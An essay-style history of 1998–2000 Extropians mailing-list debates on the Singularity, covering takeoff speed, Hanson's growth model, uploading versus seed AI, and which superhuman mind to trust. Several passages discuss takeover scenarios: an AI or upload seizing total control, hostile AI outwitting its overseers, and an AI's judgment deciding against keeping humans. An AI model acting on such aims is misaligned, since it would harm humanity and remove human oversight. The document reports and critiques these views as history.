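In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and from September 6 to 20 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Drexler, Moravec and Minsky were invited but were not among the thirteen, and Merkle was not invited, so the discussion started without the people who had done most to explain how one might copy a brain.

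Uploading nearly disappeared from the dispute. Hanson wanted to stick to Vinge's own reasoning, and he declined to answer one of Bostrom's arguments about uploads because he believed Vinge had disavowed it. Vinge replied that he didn't think he had dismissed the upload scenario, but he allowed that Hanson might understand Vinge's statements better than Vinge himself did.

In the same message, of September 16, Vinge wrote that the special virtue of uploading was that it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", since nobody has to write a copied mind. But he thought uploading in its most conservative form would give only weak superhumanity. The uploads would look superhuman to everyone else because they ran faster, but their minds would not become much greater. Even if they were immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint.

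Vinge then ranked the outcomes he would bet on, while calling such a bet really foolish:

1. A very hard takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability in a very short time, from "fine-grained" systems of many small linked computers.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", an idea he took from the writer Gregory Stock, which he expected to bring a very gentle takeoff.

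The rest of the list was an ellipsis, so uploading had no place of its own on it.

Vinge's second outcome looks less likely if uploading works. In his replies to the commentators, he described the danger as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in computers would then produce the same small gain in what programs could do. Vinge offered this only as a scenario. A copied brain would avoid much of the problem. He didn't connect this scenario to uploading, and he might have said that fast human minds were not enough for a real Singularity.

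Vinge wrote that he hoped for a soft takeoff, in which the change is gradual, and that it would be "ever so much safer" than a hard one. The deadliest case he could imagine was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win, and both taking growing risks in the final hours.

### Two thousand years in a day

Bostrom thought that weak superhumanity was enough for very rapid change. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, assumed that someone would invent a general-purpose assembler in the first half of the next century. People could then use it to upload humans and to build the computer that Drexler had sketched, which was the size of a sugar cube and had a million times the processing power of a brain. One day on that computer would give an upload a million days of experience:

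1,000,000 days ÷ 365 ≈ 2,700 years

Bostrom expected the best human minds to design better computers in that time, and to test them at molecular speed in a laboratory they controlled. With enough raw materials, they could build larger and faster machines to run on, and then machines to fetch more raw materials. He thought all this could happen in less than 24 hours.

The argument's main appeal is that it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence or on any improvement in the uploads' minds. Bostrom wanted to show that the Singularity would come no later than uploading, and he accepted that it might well come earlier.

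But it depends on assemblers, as does Drexler's forecast of a year's engineering in ten seconds. Without them, a fast upload would still have to wait for experiments and for slower people to cooperate, a limit More described for superfast human minds in his comment on Vinge. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that even millions would bring swift improvement without a sharp break.

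In a reply to Bostrom, Bryan Moss (1998) objected that chaos seems to play an important part in the brain and that computers are bad at simulating chaotic systems. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an upload only has to do something the original person might have done. Chaos makes tiny errors grow, so the upload wouldn't do exactly what the person would have done, but a simulated storm can also be realistic without matching any real storm.

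Bostrom expected designed AI to come before uploads. In his comment on Vinge, he guessed that researchers would build a mind without copying a human one, perhaps within a few years of having good enough hardware. But he thought the first superhuman minds might be uploads if the software turned out to be very hard to write and nanotechnology was available.

He had set out the timing in Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second as the least computing power that would match a brain. For the most, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron:

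10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for machines that fast.

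The higher figure is more relevant to uploading. By Bostrom's estimates, as by Moravec's, the hardware for a designed AI running efficient programs could therefore arrive before the hardware for an upload, in Bostrom's case eleven to sixteen years earlier. But Bostrom warned that nobody yet knew enough about the cortex to write such programs, and that people might learn how only after building a whole brain without them.

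For the software, Bostrom suggested learning the brain's basic principles without copying any particular person's brain. Researchers would find out which learning rules the brain uses and how an infant's brain is laid out, then let an artificial network learn from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He thought the brain might have as few as two or three learning rules. When scientists redirected visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features, which suggested that much of the cortex is general-purpose and that its detailed wiring comes from experience. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough for this approach by about 2012.

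In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure on schedule, but that he had seen no dramatic breakthrough in AI. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant only to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50 percent.

### Faster processors and faster progress

Hanson did not dispute that superhuman minds might eventually appear. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants could become very hard to imagine over a billion years. But Vinge seemed to expect the same change within a few years, and in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) asked for an argument. The closest he could find was Vinge's comparison with evolution, which he took to mean that progress speeds up as processors do.

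He objected to this on the grounds that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, even though human brains had not become any faster. He also argued that progress had hardly sped up during the twentieth century, when computers became enormously faster.

Finney replied that evening that computers could run larger and more detailed simulations than a human mind can hold, as well as faster ones, citing Deep Blue's search through billions of chess positions. He suspected that such tools make little difference below some threshold. The world's computers still had far less total power than its brains, but if trends continued, they would have far more within a few decades. If they could use problem-solving methods as good as ours, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow a thousandfold, then a millionfold.

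Hanson assumed for the sake of argument that computing power was what counted, and that it would keep growing at the same rate when it dominated the economy. This gave him "maybe a doubling time of every two years", and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Finney also worried that laboratories would produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

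Finney's threshold is a good answer to the second objection, because a tool that does a small part of the world's thinking can improve a lot without having much effect. The first objection shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, but not what faster brains would do. Hanson had shown that Vinge lacked a law connecting brain speed to the rate of progress, but he hadn't shown that the change would be slow. His own figure of a doubling every two years was fast, since the economy would grow 32-fold in a decade, which would take about eighty years at twentieth-century rates.

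Hanson found a more explicit argument on Yudkowsky's website. It supposes that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the researchers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's illustration, computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of chip researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling of computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the series of doublings forever. He added that the illustration worked as well for uploaded humans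 as for AIs, since it only requires that the researchers speed up along with their machines.

### A few big insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky's main argument was about seed AI, his term for an AI designed to improve its own design until it is superhuman. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he argued that such a program would improve in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks. Each gain in intelligence would either make the program efficient enough to find the next gain or leave it stuck, so he thought steady improvement was unlikely. He saw a similar pattern in the history of AI, with a few big wins, including neural networks and Lenat's EURISKO, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures".

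Hanson thought intelligence had nearly always grown through many small improvements. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, he wrote in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson 1998), they would all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge. McCluskey was unsure about some of the other items on Yudkowsky's list. Research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s, he wrote, and it was still hard to prove that it had helped.

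The page test is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because a big insight can take years of study to use well and still be what made the progress possible. But Hanson was right that Yudkowsky was relying on an unbuilt design. When asked where his conclusions came from, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". In the same discussion, he wrote that with a Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as the brain, he could produce a superhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

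The two men made more progress later in September, when they discussed how an AI would choose what to improve. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson imagined an AI with a list of ideas, each of which either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As the AI improves, it can try each idea more quickly. But it will have tried the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder.

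The pace of change depends heavily on the balance between these effects, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first improvement takes a week, and each one makes the AI work 10 percent faster. If each improvement also needs 10 percent more work than the one before, progress is steady at one improvement a week. If each needs only 5 percent more work, the intervals shrink, and an infinite series of improvements takes 22 weeks in total. If each needs 20 percent more, the intervals grow, and the fiftieth improvement takes 71 weeks.

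In *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected each self-improving design that programmers tried either to reach its full potential within hours or to bog down for centuries. Economies and chip design had both grown steadily for decades while people kept inventing tools to help themselves think, and Hanson took this as evidence that harder problems tend to offset better tools. Yudkowsky said the comparison didn't apply because a seed AI improves itself. Hanson replied that human cultures had been changing themselves for 50,000 years. He added that there had been sudden increases in how fast humanity grew, but no sudden hundredfold jumps in what it had.

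Yudkowsky complained that without a specific AI design to argue about, people were left with "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. On the last day of the discussion, the transhumanist Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about how fast change would be.

### An economy in which machines can do any job

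Ten days after the discussion closed, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he had finally done some formal analysis. The resulting paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with a standard model in which output depends on labor, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labor can come from humans or from machines intelligent enough to replace them.

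At first, machines that can do human jobs cost too much to build. Ordinary computers do the few jobs they are best at, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. As computers get cheaper, it eventually pays to build machines that do human jobs. From then on, wages can't exceed the cost of using a machine for the same work, so they fall along with the price of computers.

Growth speeds up for the same reason. Hanson assumed that a 1 percent increase in labor raises output by 0.25 percent, and that the figures for other capital and for computers are 0.5 and 0.02 percent. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 percent a year. Before machines replace labor, the model gives this growth rate:

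(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year

Once they do, labor's 0.25 moves from the slowly growing human population to the rapidly cheapening machines:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The smaller denominator also speeds growth, because people can now reinvest output in more workers as well as more factories. In the model, faster computers had done so little for growth by 1998 because they had a weight of only 0.02.

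The doubling time is sensitive to the assumptions. It is 27 months if people insist on human service for some jobs, so that humans retain 0.05 of labor's 0.25, and less than six months if all three weights are raised by a fifth. In another version of the model, technology improves with experience, and a tiny reduction in the human share of the work leaves the equations with no steady solution, so growth keeps accelerating. Hanson called his main figures conservative and set this version aside, but his own model could therefore produce something like the runaway growth he had doubted in Vinge's account.

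Hanson's equations treat uploads and designed AI alike. He described uploading as another possible route to the same machine intelligence, and his announcement to the list covers "uploads or AIs". The growth rate is the same whether the machines are free and repay loans for their own hardware or belong to someone who keeps their wages, as long as people can make more of them as fast as there is work to do.

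Still, the two paths fit different versions of the model. In the simplest version, machines go almost at once from doing a few special jobs to being able to do any job. A cheap upload would have roughly this effect, since it would have all of a person's skills. In a second version, which looks more like designed AI, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Even then the change could be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of the human advantage, and the advantage three quarters of the way up is three times as large as the advantage a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, provided output per person was growing by 22 percent a year.

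The model does not predict when this will start. Hanson mentioned a separate projection, based on the history of economic growth, whose median estimate was that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025, though he admitted that the uncertainty was large. American figures show no sign of such a change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, a review of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's economic forecasts, found that growth was still on trend and that real growth had exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

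### Where the path made a difference

Vinge's comparison with evolution and Hanson's growth model apply equally to uploads and designed AI, because both arguments require only minds that run on computers and get faster or cheaper as computers do. Hanson expected a spurt of growth when people first found simple ways to modify uploads, and he expected those ways to run out. The same reasoning applies to designed AI.

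The two most extreme forecasts depended on whether the path was uploading or designed AI. Yudkowsky's forecast required a mind that could understand and rewrite its own design. A seed AI would have this ability from the start, but an upload would have to do the neuroscience first. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of limit when he wrote that if the Singularity came through changes to human brains, his description of a seed AI and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant".

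Bostrom's figure of 24 hours depended on having both uploads and assemblers. If assemblers never came, a fast upload would spend much of its time waiting for physical supplies, and Hanson's figure of 18 months would be a better guide. If they did come, it would matter a great deal who was uploaded, because a few uploaded people could have more than two thousand years to decide what to do with the Earth before anyone else had finished a day's work.

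## The 1999 dispute over which kind of mind to trust

In the summer of 1999, members of the Extropians list argued about whose minds to trust, since a few fast minds might be able to decide the Earth's future in a day. The thread began under the title "longevity vs singularity". On July 22 a member who signed himself den Otter attacked Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI and hope that it would treat people well, calling it "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He was surprised that so many fierce individualists were eager to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. He wanted people to work on uploading instead and, once the technology worked, to upload everyone involved in the project at the same moment.

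Den Otter had explained his reasons in March, in an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky. He regarded any superhuman mind other than his own as an unacceptable threat, whether it had begun as a person or a program, because a human could not predict or resist it. If one member of the project went first, all the others would be at that member's mercy. If they all started at the same time, there would be several superhuman minds of about equal strength. Den Otter admitted that these minds might fight for supremacy, but he thought they would more likely compromise.

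### Four people who wanted humans to go first

Paul Hughes (1999), not the James Hughes who later debated Hanson, sided with den Otter the next day in *IA vs. AI was*. He wrote that he had been promoting intelligence amplification over AI all along, and that this issue had alienated him from the official transhumanist movement more than any other. He had a low opinion of Moravec and Minsky, whom most of the list treated as heroes. He took Minsky's behavior at an Extropian conference as a sign that many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind.

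Billy Brown, who argued with Hanson about upload wages a year later, thought uploading was far harder than most of its supporters realized. He recommended neural interfaces and brain implants, which he thought would make people smarter long before anyone could upload a whole brain and would make uploading gradual. He expected many people to be running mostly in software by the time a complete upload was possible, with the original brain as one device among many.

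Den Otter replied that he agreed entirely. He had used "uploading technology" to mean the whole range of interfaces and enhancements. He opposed scanning a brain and running a copy, because he wanted to live through the change himself and a copy would be no use to him. So the thread's main defender of uploading rejected the kind that Merkle and Hanson had described.

On July 28, More disputed much of den Otter's reasoning about what superhuman minds would want, but he too preferred to amplify human intelligence before anyone created an independent superhuman machine. Moravec seemed content for something better to replace him, whereas More wrote, "I want to *become* something better."

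Yudkowsky had nothing against intelligence amplification. He had written a guide to it, and he offered den Otter advice, brain scans and genetic material for any project den Otter started. But on August 1 he called uploading "pretty much a waste of time", and he objected strongly to slowing down other people's work so that uploading could come first. Den Otter had joked that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI wouldn't be all that hard. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but said it would delay AI by only a few years and would also kill someone working on intelligence amplification. He compared the idea to steering a car by shooting out its tires, and den Otter replied that this does at least slow the car.

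### Yudkowsky's dates

Yudkowsky called simultaneous uploading "a suggestion bordering on the absurd". He expected nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020, the first uploading in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. On that timeline, anyone who wanted people to upload together would have to hold back everything that came earlier.

| What den Otter would have to prevent | Possible from | Years to hold out if everyone waits for 2060 | Years to hold out if a first group goes in 2040 |
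|---|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2015 | 45 | 25 |
| Superhuman AI | 2020 | 40 | 20 |
| Dictators or list members uploading themselves early | 2040 | 20 | 0 |

The last column gives den Otter's correction, which was that he needed only the first group of uploads, because superhuman minds would follow immediately and anyone serious about survival had to be in that group. He thought a twenty-year timeline was still very hard but feasible. He also noticed that the dates were a problem for Yudkowsky, because the five years between nanotechnology and AI were plenty of time to wipe out civilization if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed.

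Yudkowsky's answer was to make AI arrive sooner. He described his method as projecting the future without himself in it, finding the first desirable event, and pushing as hard as possible to bring it about. He projected that nanotechnology war would come first, then AI, then uploading. He wrote that if he had expected uploading before AI, he would have been a big fan of uploading and would have bothered with AI only as a toy.

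### The war that set the deadline

In January, Yudkowsky (1999) had predicted in *Major Technologies* that the first applications of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He expected a naive laboratory to publish its work and someone else to turn the Earth into "grey goo", the enthusiasts' name for tiny machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they touch. He suggested precautions that included making researchers work in threes and, though he thought this unlikely, keeping the equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

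Den Otter thought the danger was much smaller. The world had gone more than fifty years without a nuclear war, and even a full-scale one would leave most people alive. A machine that could copy itself without any help was not basic nanotechnology, so people might already be moving into space by the time anyone built one. On Earth they could fight it with defensive machines or small nuclear bombs. A hostile AI would leave no such room for error, because it would be cleverer than everyone trying to stop it. (Den Otter also claimed that terrorists had never used biological weapons, which was wrong. Members of a religious group in Oregon had poisoned salad bars with salmonella in 1984.)

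Yudkowsky replied that the nuclear peace depended on special features of nuclear weapons. Only two countries had enough of them to damage the planet. Building an arsenal took years and a lot of money, so rivals could see it coming and keep up. Either side could retaliate after an attack, and the bombs didn't copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, one man in a laboratory might go from a single working device to a complete arsenal in hours. Nobody would have time to match him, and he would have a strong reason to strike first.

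This explains well why nuclear deterrence might not carry over, but it doesn't show that a lone researcher could move so fast. Somebody would have to design the weapons and write the software that ran them. In a plan he published in 2000, Yudkowsky conceded that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualize. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or of how long the software for each would take to write.

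He nevertheless thought the war was almost inevitable, given enough time. If he expected to die anyway, he had good reason to accept a gamble on AI that others would refuse. He saw little difference between an AI that vaporized the Earth and nanotechnology that burned it to charcoal, except that an AI "can have a conscience".

### Where 2040 came from

Yudkowsky's argument depended on a long gap between AI and uploading, which he expected in 2040. On August 1 he said that he had taken the date from Merkle's 1989 report, which he summarized as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". But Merkle had forecast a billion-dollar project within ten to twenty years, between 1999 and 2009, which is at least 31 years before Yudkowsky's date.

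The dates may differ partly because Merkle was predicting when a brain would be mapped, while Yudkowsky was predicting when an upload would work. Yudkowsky may also have added time because ten years had passed without anyone starting Merkle's project. Computing power is a less likely explanation, since Bostrom had expected supercomputers to be fast enough by 2024 at the latest.

In March Yudkowsky had given 2040 as the most realistic date for a human to become the first superhuman mind, and said this would require incredibly sophisticated nanotechnology. Merkle deliberately left nanotechnology out of his calculation. So Yudkowsky used the same year twice, for inconsistent reasons. He probably estimated the date himself and remembered Merkle's report as stronger support for it than it was.

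By Merkle's own dates, a complete brain map could have existed before either nanotechnology or AI. Whether uploading then came before AI would have depended on how long it took to turn the map into a working mind, and nobody on the list had a good estimate of that. The mistake therefore doesn't show that uploading would have come first, but Yudkowsky was much too confident in claiming that no amount of optimism or plotting could change the order.

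The dates were also hard to compare. Yudkowsky labelled them "CRNS", for Current Rate No Singularity, and explained in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that each assumed work would continue at its present pace and that none of the other technologies had arrived. But he expected nanotechnology to arrive first, and he thought nearly everything Drexler had written about, including machines for examining brains, would follow within a year of the first assembler. If the world survived that year, brain copying might arrive around 2016. AI would also come sooner, because nanotechnology would supply enormously faster computers, so only a few months might separate the two.

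### One percent against ten percent

On July 25 Yudkowsky reduced the choice to a few numbers, which Paul Hughes quoted the next day. He began with den Otter's chance of being one of the first six people to upload, out of a world population of six billion:

6 ÷ 6,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

Yudkowsky called 1% an extremely optimistic figure for den Otter's chances, and 10% an extremely pessimistic figure for the chance that AIs would be benevolent. He concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. Hughes accepted both figures for den Otter's chances, but asked what Yudkowsky considered a likely figure for AI, and why anyone should expect benevolence at all.

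The two percentages measure different things. One is a particular man's chance of getting a place in a small group, and the other is the chance that a machine treats everybody well. They are comparable only for someone who believes that the first uploads will let everyone else die, so that a place among them is the only way to survive. Den Otter came close to believing this, which gave Yudkowsky some excuse for putting it to him. Anyone else has to count the possibility that the first uploads are kind:

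chance of surviving = chance of a place + (chance of missing out × chance that the first uploads are kind)

If the chance of a place among the first uploads is 1% and the chance that those uploads are kind is, for illustration, 20%, the total is about 21%, twice the figure Yudkowsky gave for AI. Yudkowsky had himself told den Otter that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to go second, because the first ones would be more like suicide volunteers.

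Den Otter had another objection to the 1%. He didn't care whether the group had six members or 6,000, as long as they all went together, and he thought a committed transhumanist's chances were far better than average because so few other people would be interested. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed 90% of its passengers and gave the rest perfect bliss. Yudkowsky said he would want better odds too, but den Otter was offering him 1%. Yudkowsky suspected that den Otter liked the 1% because it seemed like a chance he could improve by his own efforts.

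Den Otter had a better argument than the one about group size. He argued that if uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, the fanatical altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the selfish ones probably wouldn't risk a deadly fight over it. If they didn't keep them, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put everyone's chance of survival at better than 10% and the participants' at up to 50%. Yudkowsky thought the personalities would probably not survive. In that case, uploading had no advantage to offset the extra years in which a war could happen.

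An invented calculation can compare the two paths by the chance that humanity avoids a nanotechnology war and then meets a benevolent mind. Suppose the war becomes possible in 2015 and is equally likely each year until a superhuman mind arrives, either as designed AI in 2020 or as an upload in 2040. In March Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. If 30% is the chance of avoiding war for the five years until AI, the chance of avoiding it for the twenty-five years until uploads is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Someone who shared den Otter's view of the war might put the five-year chance at 90%.

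| Chance of reaching 2020 | Chance of reaching 2040 | Good outcome from AI that is 10% likely to be benevolent | Good outcome from AI that is 50% likely to be benevolent | Good outcome from uploads that are certain to be benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 3% | 15% | 0.24% |
| 90% | 59% | 9% | 45% | 59% |

On the gloomier assumption, even perfect uploads are a much worse bet than an AI that will probably kill everyone. On the milder one, uploads are a better bet than the 10% AI if their chance of being kind is more than about 15%, and better than the 50% AI if it is above 76%. The two men could therefore have agreed on how far to trust each kind of mind and still disagreed about what to build. Den Otter seems to have realized this, since he wrote on August 1 that the answer always depended on how likely the war was and how much damage it would do.

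### Whether a superhuman mind would care about anyone

Den Otter expected superhuman minds to be selfish. In his view, evolution had given people altruism, honor and affection because they were weak and had to cooperate. A mind that could rewrite itself would drop these traits once it no longer needed them. Humans would seem as slow to it as ants do to us, but they would still be a nuisance because they could create competitors. He expected such a mind to bring everything under its control or die trying.

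More found this puzzling. By the same reasoning, he wrote, parents should keep their children ignorant to avoid competition from them. He would welcome a richer and better educated Africa because it would add to the world's ideas and goods, and he didn't see why a superhuman mind should feel differently about new uploads. He did not think total control was desirable, even if he had it himself, and he thought omnipotence was a fantasy best left to religion.

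Den Otter answered that cooperation was for the weak, arguing that a mind that could build itself more computing modules, and invent companions if it wanted any, would gain nothing from having equals. Equals would certainly use up resources and might also have hostile goals, so den Otter put their value below zero.

More's examples involve people who are, or will become, about as capable as those they trade with, so they apply less well to a mind that is to humans as humans are to ants. But den Otter's reasoning is a problem for his own plan. If powerful minds have no use for equals, each of a few hundred simultaneous uploads would prefer the others gone. He relied on their equal strength to keep the peace and suggested that AIs without feelings might keep their upgrades in step for a while, but he admitted that after that it would be "every upload for himself".

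Yudkowsky agreed that humans would be like bugs to a superhuman mind, and that it would have none of the emotions that make people cooperate, but he disagreed about selfishness. "Altruism is the default state of intelligence," he wrote, while selfishness "takes *work*". His argument started from den Otter's admission that survival was only an auxiliary goal. A rational mind will usually try to stay alive because that helps with most goals, but it values survival for the sake of those other goals, so someone whose goal was the greatest total human pleasure might sensibly die for it.

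Yudkowsky applied Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations, to the question of what the ultimate goal should be. "X should happen" is simpler than "X should happen for my benefit", so he thought a rational mind would leave itself out of its goals unless it found a reason to include itself. A mind that left itself out would be glad to see power go to anyone who shared its goals. Den Otter replied that pleasure was better than death, and that he would reject symmetry if it required him to kill himself.

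Yudkowsky was right that survival need not be an end in itself, but the step in his argument that uses Occam's razor is much weaker. Occam's razor helps people choose between explanations of the evidence. A goal doesn't explain any evidence, so being simpler doesn't make it more rational. An entirely unselfish mind could also be fatal to humans. For example, a mind that wanted to cover the Earth with mirrors would not be acting for its own benefit, but it would still need the space humans live in.

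Yudkowsky also used "altruism" in an unusual sense, to mean doing whatever is right rather than feeling good about helping or even working for the benefit of others. Den Otter said that his own dictionary called this common sense. A machine that does what it believes is right might conclude that humans are not important. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility, which explains how he could call altruism the default and still give only even odds that superhuman minds would be benevolent.

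He didn't claim to have calculated those odds. On some days he thought the chance was 10%, on others 30% or 70%, and he suggested splitting the difference and calling it a coin flip. One of his difficulties was that the sky looked empty. Many galaxies are far older than the Earth, so he was 95% sure that other civilizations had come first. If their superhuman minds were greedy, they should have eaten the Earth by now, and if they were kind, they should have sent help. Den Otter thought we might simply be the first. (By December 2004 Yudkowsky described his earlier belief in the inevitable benevolence of superintelligence as a mistake.)

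A 50% chance of human extinction bothered Yudkowsky less than it would bother most people. He had said openly that his first allegiance was to "an unspecified that-which-is-right", not to humanity, and he wanted to build a mind that could find out what that was. If it decided against keeping humans, he would accept its judgment. He would oppose anyone who tried to program the first AI either to cause human extinction or to protect people through Asimov's laws. Den Otter asked what exactly Yudkowsky was willing to kill everyone on Earth to achieve. The question was reasonable, because people who cared about human survival had to trust the engineer before they could trust the machine.

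### Messy minds and readable ones

Yudkowsky's more practical argument against uploads was that changing a human mind is dangerous. An unmodified upload would only be a fast human. To become superhuman, it would have to alter its own structure, which the brain had not evolved to tolerate. He thought the risk of "destructive insanity" was far higher for an upgraded human than for an AI designed for upgrading from the start. He also thought that whatever den Otter hoped to preserve would have a better chance in "a clean, elegant AI".

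In March Yudkowsky had gone further and said he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code. He would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing on paper, over himself. Yudkowsky thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because he didn't know how it worked.

Den Otter answered that an AI would begin as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers. Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that evolution was much more trustworthy than a human designer. He was right that a designer, unlike evolution, can plan for later changes. But nobody had built Elisson, the design he trusted. Reading a seed AI's source code is also a limited safeguard, because after a thousand improvements the AI will be running different code from what its makers inspected.

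Under den Otter's plan for testing upgrades, researchers would first upload animals, working up to apes, and then human volunteers. He suggested keen computer gamers, preferably ones who did not grasp the procedure's full potential. The procedure might be reversible if it left the brain intact. Once he was an upload himself, he would run slow copies of his mind, try different settings on them, and merge with the successful ones or delete them. When Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind, den Otter had already suggested that one might surgically remove their free will.

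The animal tests would show whether uploading worked, but not what happens when a mind becomes much smarter than any human. The slow copies are a better idea, since a damaged copy that thinks slowly is easier to stop. But the original would have to judge reliably whether each upgraded copy was sane, and after the first few upgrades the original would itself be the product of earlier experiments. The plan also treats volunteers and copies as disposable, which reflects poorly on human values.

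In March, Yudkowsky had said the Sun would freeze over before anyone trusted den Otter, who seemed willing to betray his colleagues to become superhuman. He thought any organization able to upload people would pick someone known for respecting other people's goals, and he named Lee Daniel Crocker, a fellow list member. This was a small concession to the other side, because an organization that could choose a decent person would not have to leave the first upload's values to luck or write them in code.

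Yudkowsky also thought den Otter's attitude would destroy any project that adopted it, because if only one person could win, everyone would have a reason to sabotage everyone else. He argued that an open project to build a benevolent AI could recruit programmers and charities around the world, while a secretive uploading project would have to ask people to help a few strangers become gods. Den Otter replied that anyone who joined would have an equal chance to upload, and that those who let others cheat them would have only themselves to blame.

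### The Plan to Singularity

Five months later Yudkowsky turned his side of the argument into a program of work. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message he sent to the list on 1 January 2000, announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a document of about 400 kilobytes, and set a target date of 2010, though in the plan itself he preferred 2005. Under the plan, volunteers would write an open-source framework for AI, as others had written the Linux operating system. Companies would use it for the modest purpose of making software cheaper to write and debug, and their profits would pay for better versions. Eventually a small team would run a seed AI on rented supercomputers. He thought a project with two programmers would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

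In the plan, Yudkowsky answered den Otter in more general terms. He doubted it mattered whether a fully grown superhuman mind had started as a human baby or a baby AI. He also argued that even if uploads were likely to be nicer, their supporters should not sabotage AI, because fighting between the two camps would delay both technologies, which would make a nanotechnology war more likely.

His deadline had meanwhile moved closer. He had taken 2015 for nanotechnology from a forecast Drexler gave *Wired* in 1995. After several technical advances and some large investments, he put the even-odds date at 2010 or earlier. His date for AI stayed at 2020, so the gap AI had to close doubled from five years to ten. He thought AI could still close it because programmers were easy to fund and their work was fairly easy to speed up. Uploading had a thirty-year gap, and he called closing it "basically impossible".

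Brown's proposal did better than uploading in these figures. Yudkowsky expected devices that link a brain directly to a computer by 2020, the same year he expected AI. He could rule out uploading on timing, but he couldn't rank these devices below AI for the same reason, so he had to rely on the claim that AI was easier to accelerate.

The plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky's first priority was to keep some humans alive, probably in self-sufficient space stations, and he wanted engineers to start designing these before the first assembler existed. If nuclear war broke out instead, he wanted time capsules of AI research stored somewhere safe, such as Australia, so that the survivors could do better in the next race.

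He thought the most effective preparation would be to design a seed AI for the computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It could be fairly stupid and compensate by searching vast numbers of possibilities, as Deep Blue did in chess. If it worked, superhuman AI might arrive almost as soon as the new computers were ready. He admitted that nobody knew whether brute force could reach human intelligence.

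If that failed, he was willing to try amplifying a human brain. Doctors would attach tiny machines to individual neurons, hoping to make someone clever enough to write the AI or deal with the crisis. But machines that work safely inside a brain are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. The patient would need a design finished in advance, a willingness to accept safety risks, or help from whoever already controlled the technology.

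## The order of arrival as a safety question, 2001 to 2026

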